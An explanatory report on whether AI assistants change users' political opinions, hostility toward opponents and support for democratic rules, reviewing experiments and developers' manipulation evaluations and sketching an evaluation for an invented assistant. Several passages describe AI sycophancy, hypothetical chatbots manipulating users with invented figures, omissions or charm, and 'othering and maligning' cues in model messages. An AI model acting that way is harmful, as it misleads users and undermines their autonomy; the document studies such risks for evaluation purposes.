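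An earlier experiment without AI found that arguing the other side does work. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, recruited 203 students to argue either for their own side or for the other on issues such as abortion law. In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person; here, judges tried to tell students who believed what they argued from those who were pretending. Students earned a reward if the judges both preferred their arguments and thought they were sincere.

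Of these students, 153 debated another person in an anonymous text chat, and 50 only wrote down their arguments. The researchers recorded each participant's position on the issue and, separately, their warmth toward someone who disagreed with them. They did this before the activity, immediately after it and typically about two weeks later. The table shows the average changes, in scale points, among people who argued the other side. Positive numbers mean a move toward the other side's position or greater warmth, and asterisks mark changes unlikely to be due to chance.

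| Activity | Opinion, immediately | Opinion, at follow-up | Warmth, immediately | Warmth, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.91* | +0.73* | +0.45* | −0.15 |
| Debating | +0.61* | +0.50* | +0.26* | +0.37* |

The researchers conclude that both activities changed opinions for weeks but only debating reduced animosity for that long. The evidence about debating is weak because they ran the debates in 2023 and early 2024 and the writing sessions around the November 2024 election, so different events may have affected the two groups. They randomly assigned sides within the debates, but people who argued the other side did not become detectably warmer than people who argued their own, either immediately or at follow-up.

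The evidence from the writers is better controlled, although there were few of them. Immediately after writing, people who wrote for the other side had moved 0.79 steps further toward it than people who wrote for their own side, and the difference was the same at follow-up. The same people also showed 0.56 steps more warmth immediately after writing, but that difference had disappeared at follow-up.

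The extra warmth is also unlikely to have come from students who had changed sides and so rated different people the second time. If it had, it would have lasted as long as their new opinions did.

Gamba and colleagues' results seem to contradict Zhu's, since arguing the other side moved opinions more than arguing one's own in Gamba's experiment but less in Zhu's. The quality of the opposing arguments people heard may explain the difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was about three times as persuasive as ordinary members of the public. Listening to a good AI debater may therefore change more minds than coming up with the other side's arguments oneself, while coming up with them may work better than listening to another student. Gamba's students also had 25 minutes to prepare and a reward for sounding sincere, so they may have thought harder about the other side than Zhu's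 participants did.

### Which effects lasted

The four studies produced different combinations of effects.

| Study | Own opinion | Feelings toward the other side | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No measurable change | Warmer, especially after an agreeing opponent | After a month, greater perceived distance from own party |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Measured only before | Warmer | After a week, little or none of the warmth |
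| Zhu and colleagues | Moved toward the other side | Less difference between allies and opponents | Not tested with the same opponents |
| Gamba and colleagues | Moved toward the other side | Warmer | After about two weeks, the change in opinion; warmth only among debaters |

In Walter's Ukraine experiment, the bot moderated people's opinions without detectably changing their warmth toward opponents, while in Kim's experiment, an agreeing opponent made people warmer without detectably changing their opinions. Kim's result suggests that hostility doesn't depend only on people's own opinions. It could still depend on how much disagreement they perceive, which fell sharply in the same conversations. An evaluator who records only opinions and warmth would miss that change.

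Changes in opinion may also last longer than changes in feeling. Warmth mostly disappeared within a week in Lira Luttges' last study and within a month in Kim's, while Walter found that opinions were somewhat more moderate after a month. These experiments used different topics and measures, so comparing them is risky, and the only direct comparison comes from Gamba's small group of writers. One plausible reason is that people can remember a good argument about abortion law, while the daily news gives them new reasons to dislike the other party.

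Zhu's participants came back after two weeks, debated a new topic, such as expanding the Supreme Court, and rated the people who agreed and disagreed with them about it. The difference between their ratings of allies and opponents had gone back up. Because the topic had changed, that result can't show whether their new feelings about the earlier opponents lasted. Someone who has warmed to opponents of mail voting may still dislike people who want a larger Supreme Court.

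Repeated treatments might make warmth toward the other party last. *Durably Reducing Partisan Animosity Through Multiple Scalable Treatments* reports that three brief treatments over a week reduced partisan animosity for at least a month. The treatments showed members of the two parties getting along, corrected beliefs about each other's views and pointed out similarities between the parties. A bot that represents the other party could do much the same in several short conversations, but Lira Luttges and colleagues tested only one conversation per person.

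## Whether civil text shows less hostility

The chatbot experiments asked people how they felt. Most people who argue about politics online never take part in such a study, but researchers can read their comments. Some researchers score how hostile those comments are and treat a lower score as a sign that people have become less hostile. AI makes this inference riskier, because an assistant can make a comment sound less hostile without changing how the writer feels.

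### Scoring text

A *toxicity classifier* predicts how people would judge a comment. Detoxify, for example, was trained on comments labeled by human raters. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of raters who would call a comment toxic. "Those people are vermin" would probably score high, while "I would never trust one of them with my children" would probably score low, even though it is also hostile.

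Another method represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a comment gives a vector c. If h is the vector for "hate", then

hostility = (c · h) / (|c| × |h|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. In a validation test, this method agreed with expert ratings on whether a comment was hostile 74% of the time. The method ignores word order, and a comment condemning hate crimes could score high because of its vocabulary.

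Neither score depends on whom the comment is about. Someone who insults their own party's leaders can score as high as someone who insults the other party's voters, so these methods measure incivility in general rather than hostility toward an outgroup.

Researchers can ask a general-purpose language model to look for more specific signs of hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) had one check political posts on X for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, even if it contained no rude words.

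Researchers can also estimate a comment's ideological position from its text. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) used phrases from speeches in the 2021 Congressional Record to calculate each comment's *slant*, from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). In those speeches, Democrats more often used phrases such as "gun violence", and Republicans more often used ones such as "gas prices" and "voter ID laws".

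This measure is crude. A liberal who writes that voter ID laws are racist is using a Republican phrase, and at least half of the comments had a slant of zero. The researchers also compared slant with the output of seven machine-learning classifiers of political text. All seven correlations were positive, but the largest was about 0.03. The classifiers may also be bad at classifying short comments, but methods that are supposed to measure the same thing should agree far more.

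### Reddit comments after ChatGPT's release

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with the three months after it. To allow for seasonal changes, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

They concluded that ChatGPT made the forum more ideologically divided but more civil. The table shows how average scores changed after November 30 in each winter. The last column is the effect they report, which is the second change minus the first. (The figures for 2022–23 follow from adding their estimates.)

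| Measure and authors | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23 | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Slant, conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Hostility, liberal-leaning | −0.0002 | −0.0041 | −0.0039 |
| Hostility, conservative-leaning | −0.0002 | −0.0045 | −0.0043 |
| Toxicity, liberal-leaning | −0.0005 | −0.0027 | −0.0022 |
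| Toxicity, conservative-leaning | +0.0003 | −0.0014 | −0.0017 |

All of these effects are small, with a d of about 0.08 for slant, 0.03 to 0.04 for hostility and less than 0.01 for toxicity. The toxicity effects are also not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers say that the drop in toxicity would move a typical comment from the median to the 20th percentile, but the median comment's toxicity is only 0.003, so this shift is a very small absolute change.

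The ideological result has a bigger problem because both groups moved very slightly in the liberal direction after ChatGPT's release and did not move apart. The reported divergence comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved toward the center.

That earlier movement looks like regression to the mean. The researchers classified commenters as liberal- or conservative-leaning by their comments from June 1 to December 1, 2021. Someone who happened to complain about gas prices that fall counted as conservative-leaning, and would probably use fewer Republican phrases over the winter. This drift was over by the fall of 2022, so there was no reason to expect it again. Subtracting it from the change in 2022–23 makes it look as though ChatGPT pushed people apart.

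The reported effect was about four times larger among people who commented less often. The researchers take this as a sign of AI use, because this group's comments also became longer and more predictable relative to the year before. But a classification based on few comments is less reliable, so regression to the mean should also be strongest in this group. The researchers acknowledge that they found a departure from the 2021 pattern rather than an absolute divergence. They also found no polarization when they repeated the analysis with earlier release dates, but an error tied to the end of the classification period need not show up at other dates.

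The evidence on civility is better, because hostility fell after ChatGPT's release and had hardly changed the previous winter. But the release came shortly after the campaign for the November 8 midterm elections, and people may have calmed down once the campaign was over. The researchers describe checks for the midterms' effect on slant, but not on civility.

Conservative-leaning authors' hostility scores also fell about as much in replies to other conservatives (0.0058) as in replies to liberals (0.0055). The difference in hostility between replies to opponents and replies to allies is the closest these data come to a gap score, and it hardly changed. The result is therefore better described as "more civil" than as "less affectively polarized".

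### Detecting AI help

Reddit doesn't record who used ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues looked for signs of it in the text. They counted words and passive verbs, measured how well GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, predicted each comment, and used an OpenAI detector to estimate the probability that a human wrote it. For some analyses, they treated the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted.

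The detector's average estimate of the probability of human authorship was only 29%, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. It clearly mistook a lot of human writing for AI writing. The researchers argue that random errors average out over millions of comments. Averaging helps with overall trends, but it doesn't separate human from AI-assisted comments more accurately.

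That separation matters for two of their findings. The first is that comments they classified as human also became more civil, which they attribute to people adapting to a more polite forum. But the end of the election campaign could also have made comments more civil, and some of the comments classified as human may have been written with AI help.

The second is that supposedly AI-assisted replies moved toward the slant of the post they answered. The researchers see this as sycophancy, which would reinforce views when allies reply to each other and moderate them when opponents do. But an assistant that opens by restating the other person's point will repeat that person's phrases. "I understand that you're worried about illegal immigration" contains a Republican phrase even if the reply goes on to argue for admitting more immigrants.

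### Who feels less hostile?

Even if toxicity were detected perfectly and there were no election, a drop in toxicity would not show that commenters felt less hostile. Suppose Dana writes, "Anyone who wants fewer immigrants is a heartless idiot." She asks an assistant to make the comment more constructive, and posts, "I'm concerned about how these restrictions would affect families." The comment is now civil, but her warmth toward her opponents may still be 25. Its tone depends on both her feelings and the assistant's editing, and nobody can tell from the comment alone how much each contributed.

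Editing very few comments would be enough to produce the change on Reddit. If an assistant lowers the toxicity of a hostile draft from 0.60 to 0.05, editing one comment in 275 this way lowers the average by 0.002. Wang and colleagues accept that text can't show changes in users' underlying attitudes, and say their results describe what people posted.

The wording of Dana's comment still matters because other users read it without knowing how she feels. If the edited version leaves them less hostile than the original would have, the assistant has done some good even if Dana is as angry as before. A text score may therefore be more useful for predicting readers' feelings than for inferring the writer's.

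Some evidence suggests that readers react to hostile text. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm's selection expressed 0.24 standard deviations more animosity toward the outgroup and made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their own outgroup. The selected tweets were also angrier and more partisan, so animosity may not be the only cause.

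In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary the tone, justification and willingness to compromise in political messages. Together, the improvements made high-quality replies roughly 1.6 to 2 times as likely and left readers more open to other viewpoints, but did not detectably change their political attitudes. However, someone who writes a thoughtful reply may still dislike the person who receives it.

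### Asking the writer and the reader

An early experiment with AI editing avoided this problem by surveying both people in each conversation. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 and paired each with someone who disagreed about US gun laws. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, before sending certain messages.

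Each time, the assistant offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one affirmed that holding a different view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. Participants could accept a suggestion, edit it or send their original message. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. In a text analysis, the accepted versions contained more hedging, agreement and acknowledgment than the originals but covered the same topics.

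Afterward, participants answered five questions about the conversation, such as whether they had felt understood. Four more questions measured *democratic reciprocity*, the willingness to respect opponents' views and let opponents argue for them. These four asked about people in general who disagreed with the participant on gun regulation, not just the conversation partner.

When the assistant made at least one suggestion, the partners of assisted writers rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted conversations did, and scored about 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. The difference in reciprocity was about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions. Only 44% of participants were in conversations that long, so the larger figure relies on the assumption that the assistant did not affect who stayed.

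The assisted writers did not rate the conversation any higher, but their democratic reciprocity was also higher than the unassisted group's, and close to their partners'. This is some evidence that AI editing changes more than the text. However, the writers had seen a tutorial and repeated suggestions for showing respect, so they could have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. Their partners saw only the finished messages, so the partners' answers are more convincing.

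The assistant did not change either person's views on gun policy any more than an unassisted conversation did. The experiment therefore separates opinions from respect for opponents' right to speak, which is different from warmth toward them. Dana could have that respect and still rate her opponents at 25 on the thermometer. When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the effects had lasted.

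### Reranking hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues also used AI to process text, but they measured the result with a feeling thermometer. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds on X. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds.

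Participants rated their feelings toward the other party in short surveys within the feed, and their feelings toward people in that party in a survey after the experiment. The table shows how their ratings differed from those of the control groups, in points out of 100.

| Change to the feed | Warmth, within the feed | Warmth, after the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +3.2 | +2.1 |
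| More hostile posts | −2.6 | −2.5 |

The two later differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-point increase runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Demand effects are unlikely to explain the results, because 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, and the rest guessed wrong about what it did.

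The changes to the feed also raised or lowered anger by about 5 points while people were scrolling. The later survey, which asked how often people had felt various emotions over the previous week, found no significant difference. Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted, because the researchers measured it only once after the experiment, the following day.

This design gives much better evidence about feelings than the Reddit study, because the language model only selected the posts and the participants reported their own feelings. However, it measures only the readers, not the people who wrote the posts. It also doesn't fully separate hostility from politics. Only political posts could count as hostile, so adding or removing hostile posts probably also changed how much politics people saw. A comparison group whose feeds gained or lost the same number of friendly political posts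 would show how much this mattered.

In an exploratory analysis, people who saw a larger share of posts expressing open animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, or biased evaluation of politicized facts ended up colder toward the other party. A writer can express the last two in civil language. An assistant that removes the insults from such a post might greatly improve its toxicity score while leaving in the content that makes readers colder.

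## What less hostility does and does not change

Warmth toward political opponents is worth something in itself, since few people want neighbors who despise them. But many researchers want to reduce hostility for a further reason, which is that they think it endangers democracy. Applied to AI assistants, their argument has three steps:

1. Hostility toward the other side weakens people's support for democratic rules and their willingness to cooperate.
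2. Some assistants make users less hostile.
3. Those assistants therefore help protect democratic rules and cooperation.

The experiments with simulated opponents support the second step, at least for a few days. The review article *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America?* calls the first step "hotly debated".

There are two main reasons to expect hostility to have this effect. People who see their opponents as a threat have a motive to keep them out of power, even by unfair means. And people who support democratic principles in general may make exceptions for a group they hate.

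Jon Kingzette and colleagues (2021) found some support for this in US surveys. In 2019, under a Republican president, the more affectively polarized Republicans were less supportive of constitutional protections, while the more polarized Democrats were more supportive. In 2012, under a Democratic president, the pattern was reversed. Hostility was therefore associated with weaker support for these protections only when people's own party held the presidency. But this is a correlation, and committed partisans may learn both whom to dislike and which rules to defend from their party's leaders. In that case, reducing the dislike would leave their views about the rules unchanged.

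### Making people warmer and looking for effects

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested the first step by changing people's feelings experimentally. In four of their five surveys, they used a *trust game*, in which one player receives money and can send some to a second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends $4, the second gets $12, and returning $6 would leave both better off.

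All participants played second and believed that the first player supported the other party. The researchers randomly decided whether the first player trusted them with a large share of the money in all three rounds or sent nothing each time, and led participants to think that the decision was based mainly on their party.

The trusting opponents made people feel much warmer toward the other party. Across all five surveys of 12,341 people in total, the researchers equate the change in feeling with undoing three decades of growing polarization. People also became more comfortable with the idea of contact with the other party's supporters.

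The researchers then looked for political effects and found none. Support for breaking democratic norms and for partisan violence did not change. Participants also read about situations in which their party could gain by violating a norm, and they made the same choices whether the opponents had trusted or snubbed them. Some participants learned how their own member of Congress had voted on three issues. Warmer feelings did not make them more willing to punish a representative from their own party for votes they disagreed with, or to reward one for working with the other party.

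Broockman and colleagues argue that specific political judgments depend on things like the state of the economy or a candidate's positions, which are more relevant than feelings about a party. Abstract survey questions leave these things out, so feelings have more influence on the answers. That would explain why discomfort with hypothetical contact changed when nothing else did.

The experiments have two limits that matter for AI. The trust game mostly made people warmer, so it can't show how an assistant that increases hostility would affect democratic attitudes. And briefly raising warmth to its level of thirty years ago doesn't restore the politics of that time. If hostility has slowly led voters to choose leaders and news sources that excuse rule-breaking, a few minutes of warmer feelings would not reverse that.

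Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, reached the same conclusion using different methods. In three studies with 8,385 people, participants described someone they liked from the other party, learned what the other party's supporters really thought about policies, or watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and John McCain. Each treatment improved feelings toward the other party by about 2 to 4 points out of 100. None reduced support for an undemocratic candidate, for suppressing the other party's votes through redistricting, or for violence.

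The same studies used a "joy of destruction" game, in which people could give up some of their own money to reduce an opponent's earnings. Unlike a dictator game, it measures willingness to harm. Correcting beliefs about policies made people warmer but no less willing to destroy an opponent's money.

A change of 2 to 4 points in warmth may be too small for a fair test of whether warmth affects support for undemocratic practices. If each extra point of warmth lowered that support by 0.2 points, a 3-point gain would lower it by 0.6 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2 points in an experiment with 1,000 people in each group. The trust game experiments are more convincing in this respect because they changed feelings much more.

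Conversations between people also changed feelings a lot. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for the video calls about a perfect day, but only some participants knew that their partner was from the other party. Knowing this reduced affective polarization by enough to reverse about two decades of increase, although the effect had faded three months later. The benefit almost disappeared among pairs asked to discuss why they supported their own party or disliked the other one.

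Even the successful conversations hardly changed attitudes toward democracy, as Santoro and Broockman had predicted. They reasoned that a pleasant chat would affect someone's politics only if warmth toward the other party's voters led to warmth toward its politicians, and then to a willingness to vote across party lines or defend democratic norms. They doubted that warmth would extend from voters to politicians, because people feel differently about the two groups.

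### Twenty-five ways to reduce hostility

A *megastudy* tests many treatments at once against the same control group. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues invited academics and activists to propose treatments. They received 252 proposals and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans, measuring eight outcomes on scales from 0 to 100.

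Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced partisan animosity, as measured by a feeling thermometer combined with a dictator game. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and only five reduced support for partisan violence.

The study tested many treatments, so the researchers could check whether those that reduced animosity most also had the largest effects on other attitudes. The table shows how treatments' effects on animosity correlated with their effects on each of the other outcomes.

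| Other outcome | Correlation with the effect on animosity |
|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 |
| Reluctance to have contact with opponents | 0.71 |
| Biased judgment of politicized facts | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 |

The researchers asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners who work on polarization to forecast the results. Both groups expected correlations of about 0.5 for the last two rows, so many specialists believed that hostility and undemocratic attitudes go together. With only 25 treatments, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way. The result for undemocratic practices is therefore consistent with the forecasts, but the result for violence is hard to reconcile with them.

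The difference is clearer in individual treatments. One told participants that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict. It reduced animosity by 10.2 points, more than almost any other treatment, but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. Two other treatments also reduced animosity and increased support for undemocratic practices. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed lowered support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for violence by 2.3, so even these two attitudes can move in opposite directions.

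The treatment that reduced support for undemocratic practices most, by 5.8 points, corrected people's beliefs about the other party's supporters. Participants estimated how many of those supporters would back undemocratic actions, then saw survey data showing that few would. This fits the idea that people are more willing to break the rules when they think the other side will break them first. A treatment in which a chatbot corrected people's beliefs about the two parties' policy positions reduced animosity by 3.3 points, but was not among those that clearly reduced support for undemocratic practices or violence. An assistant might therefore reduce support for undemocratic practices more by giving accurate information about opponents' commitment to democracy than by making opponents likable.

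The megastudy also contains the best American evidence for the first step of the argument. Treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce people's willingness to vote for a candidate of their own party who had violated democratic principles. This makes sense because rejecting such a candidate may help the other party win, which is easier to accept for someone who dislikes that party less. However, the 2022 studies found no effect on support for an undemocratic candidate. A treatment can also reduce both animosity and support for such a candidate without one causing the other.

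About two weeks later, the effects on animosity that the researchers measured again had shrunk to 32% of their original size, and the effects on undemocratic practices had shrunk to 7%.

### Results from other countries

The American results may not apply elsewhere. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine countries that supports the first step more strongly. In the spring of 2022, about 18,000 people named the party whose supporters they liked most and the one whose supporters they liked least. A randomly chosen third then read that research shows the two groups have "quite a lot in common" and wrote down at least three things the groups shared, while the control group did neither.

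This short exercise raised warmth toward the least-liked group by about 3 to 10 points in six of the countries, although the increase in the United States could be due to chance.

| Country | Change in warmth | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About +10 | Less avoidance and discrimination, better democratic attitudes |
| Poland | About +7 | Less avoidance and discrimination, better democratic attitudes |
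| Germany | +3 to +5 | Less discrimination, some improvement in democratic attitudes |
| Sweden | +3 to +5 | Less discrimination, more support for compromise |
| Italy | +3 to +5 | Little improvement, and some attitudes got worse |
| United States | About +3 | Little or none |
| France | About 0 | Somewhat less avoidance |
| Brazil | About 0 | Slightly less support for undemocratic norms |
| Spain | About 0 | Mostly none, but more support for aggression |

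Across all nine countries, people who did the exercise were less inclined to avoid opponents or to approve of discrimination against them. They were also more supportive of everyone's right to vote and of the disliked party's right to take part in elections. Support for aggression, satisfaction with democracy and the intention to vote did not change, although all three correlate with hostility in ordinary surveys.

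Berntzen, one of the researchers, says they found "a clear causal relationship" between polarization and these attitudes. The exercise clearly had effects, but it is less certain that warmth caused them. In France and Brazil, some attitudes improved although warmth did not, so thinking about what one shares with opponents may affect those attitudes directly. The researchers also estimated how much different feelings contributed to the effect, and found that feelings about the opposing party's supporters mattered far more than feelings about its politicians. If that is right, warmth toward ordinary opponents can affect democratic attitudes without first making people warmer toward politicians, contrary to Santoro and Broockman's reasoning. But the researchers did not randomly assign those feelings separately, so the estimate is only suggestive.

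The researchers suspect that Americans' views about democracy and their opponents have hardened after years of public argument about polarization. This is speculation, but the American result agrees with earlier experiments in the United States. Most experiments with AI assistants also use American participants, so if those participants come to feel warmer toward their opponents, that is poor evidence of a gain for democracy. The same change in Britain or Poland might be better evidence.

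### What AI conversations did to democratic attitudes

Few AI experiments have measured attitudes toward democratic rules. Zhu and colleagues had participants debate a chatbot or write an essay, and asked about their support for democratic norms and their political intolerance, roughly a readiness to restrict opponents' rights. They had hoped an AI partner would increase support for the norms and reduce intolerance.

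The AI conversation made people no more tolerant than writing an essay did. Among participants who argued for their own view, support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay writers (d = 0.35), even though the conversation had seemed to reduce hostility more than the essay did in the same comparison. An evaluator who measured only hostility would have missed this possible harm.

The harm is far from certain. Only 58 people wrote essays, and they were split between two versions of the task. The researchers treated the result as exploratory and did not correct it for the number of tests. The scales also made improvement hard to detect. Before the conversation, 44% of answers already showed the highest possible support for democratic norms and 40% showed the lowest possible intolerance, so those answers could not improve.

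Later results were more favorable but no more conclusive. People who argued against their own view in both sessions had become slightly more supportive of democratic norms by the end. Political intolerance fell during the first AI conversation, whichever side people argued, but had returned to its original level two weeks later. By then a third of the participants had dropped out, and too few essay writers remained for a reliable comparison.

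How the chatbot converses may matter here too. Among people who argued against their own view, those whose chatbot looked for common ground were afterward more supportive of democratic norms than those whose chatbot tried to win (d = 0.26). Argyle and colleagues' message assistant also made people more willing to hear opponents out, which is a democratic attitude but not the same as accepting an election those opponents have won.

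### Whether less hostility is better

Even a perfect measurement of a change in opinion or hostility doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. If Dana lowers her support for admitting more immigrants from 70 to 55 because an assistant gave her accurate figures she hadn't known, she has learned something. If the figures were invented, or if the assistant left out everything that supported her view, it has manipulated her, even though the 15-point change is the same.

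A more moderate opinion also isn't necessarily a better one. A century and a half ago, the moderate position on women's suffrage might have been that only some women should be allowed to vote.

Hostility raises a similar problem. It may be prejudice, as when someone despises millions of people because of the party they vote for, or it may be a reasonable response to a threat. Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, who study political communication, argue that research on polarization pays too little attention to inequality between groups. Conflict can increase when people who lack equal rights demand them and others resist. In that case, calming everyone down would favor those who benefit from the inequality.

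Funders of work on polarization have the same disagreement. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kleinfeld (2023) writes that some philanthropists call for civility, while others support activism because they see polarization as a by-product of progress toward a more just society.

Suppose a party promises to take away naturalized citizens' right to vote. Dana's friend Amir, a naturalized citizen, rates its supporters at 10. A chatbot posing as a friendly supporter raises his rating to 30. By the measures used in most of these experiments, that is a success, but Amir's rights are no safer, and he may now be less inclined to defend them. Similarly, some German and Swedish voters probably see refusing to cooperate with radical-right parties as a defense of democracy, and would see a greater willingness to compromise as a loss.

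But people often overestimate the threat. The megastudy's most effective correction worked because participants thought the other party's supporters were much less committed to democracy than those supporters actually were. Hostility toward voters can also be unfair when the threat comes from their leaders. Nearly everyone who hates an opposing group believes the group deserves it, so an evaluator can't exempt hostility just because it feels justified.

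Part of the dispute is about facts, which an evaluator can check. If Amir's rating rises because he has learned, correctly, that most of the party's supporters oppose its plan, his new feelings are better informed than his old ones. They are worse informed if the rating rises because the chatbot was charming or hid the plan from him. Experiments cannot answer the remaining questions of value, such as how warmly people ought to feel toward those who really do want to take away their rights.

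### What each concern requires

People who worry about AI and politics have different harms in mind, and no single outcome covers them all.

| Concern | What the evaluator needs to measure | What can't replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Voter autonomy | Opinion change, the accuracy and balance of the assistant's claims, and whether users knew it was trying to persuade them | Low hostility, because a friendly assistant can still manipulate |
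| Social peace | Warmth toward ordinary people on the other side, and willingness to live, work and talk with them | More moderate opinions, because people can agree more and dislike each other as much as before |
| Democratic rules | Support for specific undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and political violence | Greater warmth, because most American experiments that raised it found no change in support for democratic rules |

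Warmth is a fairly good guide to social peace. In both the trust game experiments and the megastudy, people who became warmer also became more comfortable with contact. To measure attitudes toward democratic rules, an evaluator has to ask about the rules themselves, and ask about practices and violence separately, since the video about democratic collapse improved one and worsened the other. Many people already give the most democratic answer available, so these questions detect damage better than improvement. This is much less of a drawback for a developer checking whether an assistant is doing harm than for researchers who hope to strengthen democracy with a chatbot.

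## How to design an evaluation that separates the two

AI developers and public institutes already test whether models can persuade or manipulate people. The main outcomes in these tests are what people believe, know or do, or sometimes only what the model writes. They don't include feelings toward groups of people.

### What developers and institutes measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists five more areas for research, and persuasion is on neither list. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach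 exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a provisional threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how the company tests for this, and Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its testing of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations. In the paper's experiments, 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India learned about a choice in public policy, finance or health, either from a model that favored one option or from a set of cards. The researchers recorded whether people's beliefs strengthened or reversed, and whether people then acted on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their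 bonus.

In these experiments, the researchers measured hostility only in the model's messages. They searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, and "othering and maligning" was one of the three most common. However, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behavior. Evaluators therefore can't infer users' hostility from an assistant's language, but hostile language is a reason to ask users how they feel about the people the assistant maligned.

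Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, on running a simulated influence campaign. A version trained only to be helpful scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold. However, Anthropic notes that the test seems to be saturated, so it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. The company also tests its models for political even-handedness and election integrity. These tests examine what a model writes or does and involve no users, so they can't measure changes in users' feelings.

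The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does study users. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* presents the large 2025 persuasion study in *Science*, which measured political attitudes. In another AISI study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 UK residents researched political issues with a chatbot or a search engine. The researchers measured belief in true and false statements, trust in institutions and experts, political views, and "extremism".

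That last label is misleading because the researchers counted a change in extremism whenever someone's view crossed the midpoint of the scale. A move from mild opposition to mild support would count, but a move from mild to total opposition would not. An evaluation using this definition could result in a finding of "no change in extremism" that misses every user whose existing view hardened.

### Questions for an invented assistant

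Suppose a company wants to know whether its new assistant, Juniper, changes users' opinions about immigration, their feelings about people who disagree with them, or both. Nobody has told Juniper to persuade anyone. Participants answer the questions in the table before and after a ten-minute conversation with Juniper, except the last question, which they answer only afterward.

| Outcome | What participants do |
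|---|---|
| Opinion | Rate agreement from 0 to 100 with three statements, such as "The country should admit more immigrants" |
| Warmth | Rate people who want more immigrants, and people who want fewer, on separate thermometers |
| Moral judgment | Say whether people in each group lack integrity |
| Perceived positions | Guess how people in each group would rate the three statements, on average |
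| Behavior | Accept or decline a ten-minute chat with someone from one of the groups |

Juniper argues for no particular side, so the average change in opinion is hard to interpret. If Juniper flatters everyone, supporters of immigration become more supportive and opponents more opposed, and these changes may cancel out in the average. The evaluator can instead record which side each person starts on and count movement toward that side as positive. Dana's move from 70 to 80 is then +10, and so is an opponent's move from 30 to 20.

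This measure can instead miss a shift that both camps share. If Juniper persuades both camps to want five points more immigration, supporters score +5 and opponents −5, which cancel out. The evaluator should also report the change in each camp. People who start at exactly 50 have no side, so the evaluator analyzes them separately. Grouping people this way doesn't undermine the randomization, because the groups depend only on answers given before the conversation.

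The warmth questions ask about people who hold a named position, so a user who changes sides still rates the same groups the second time. The evaluator reports warmth toward each group separately and includes the gap score only as a supplement, if at all.

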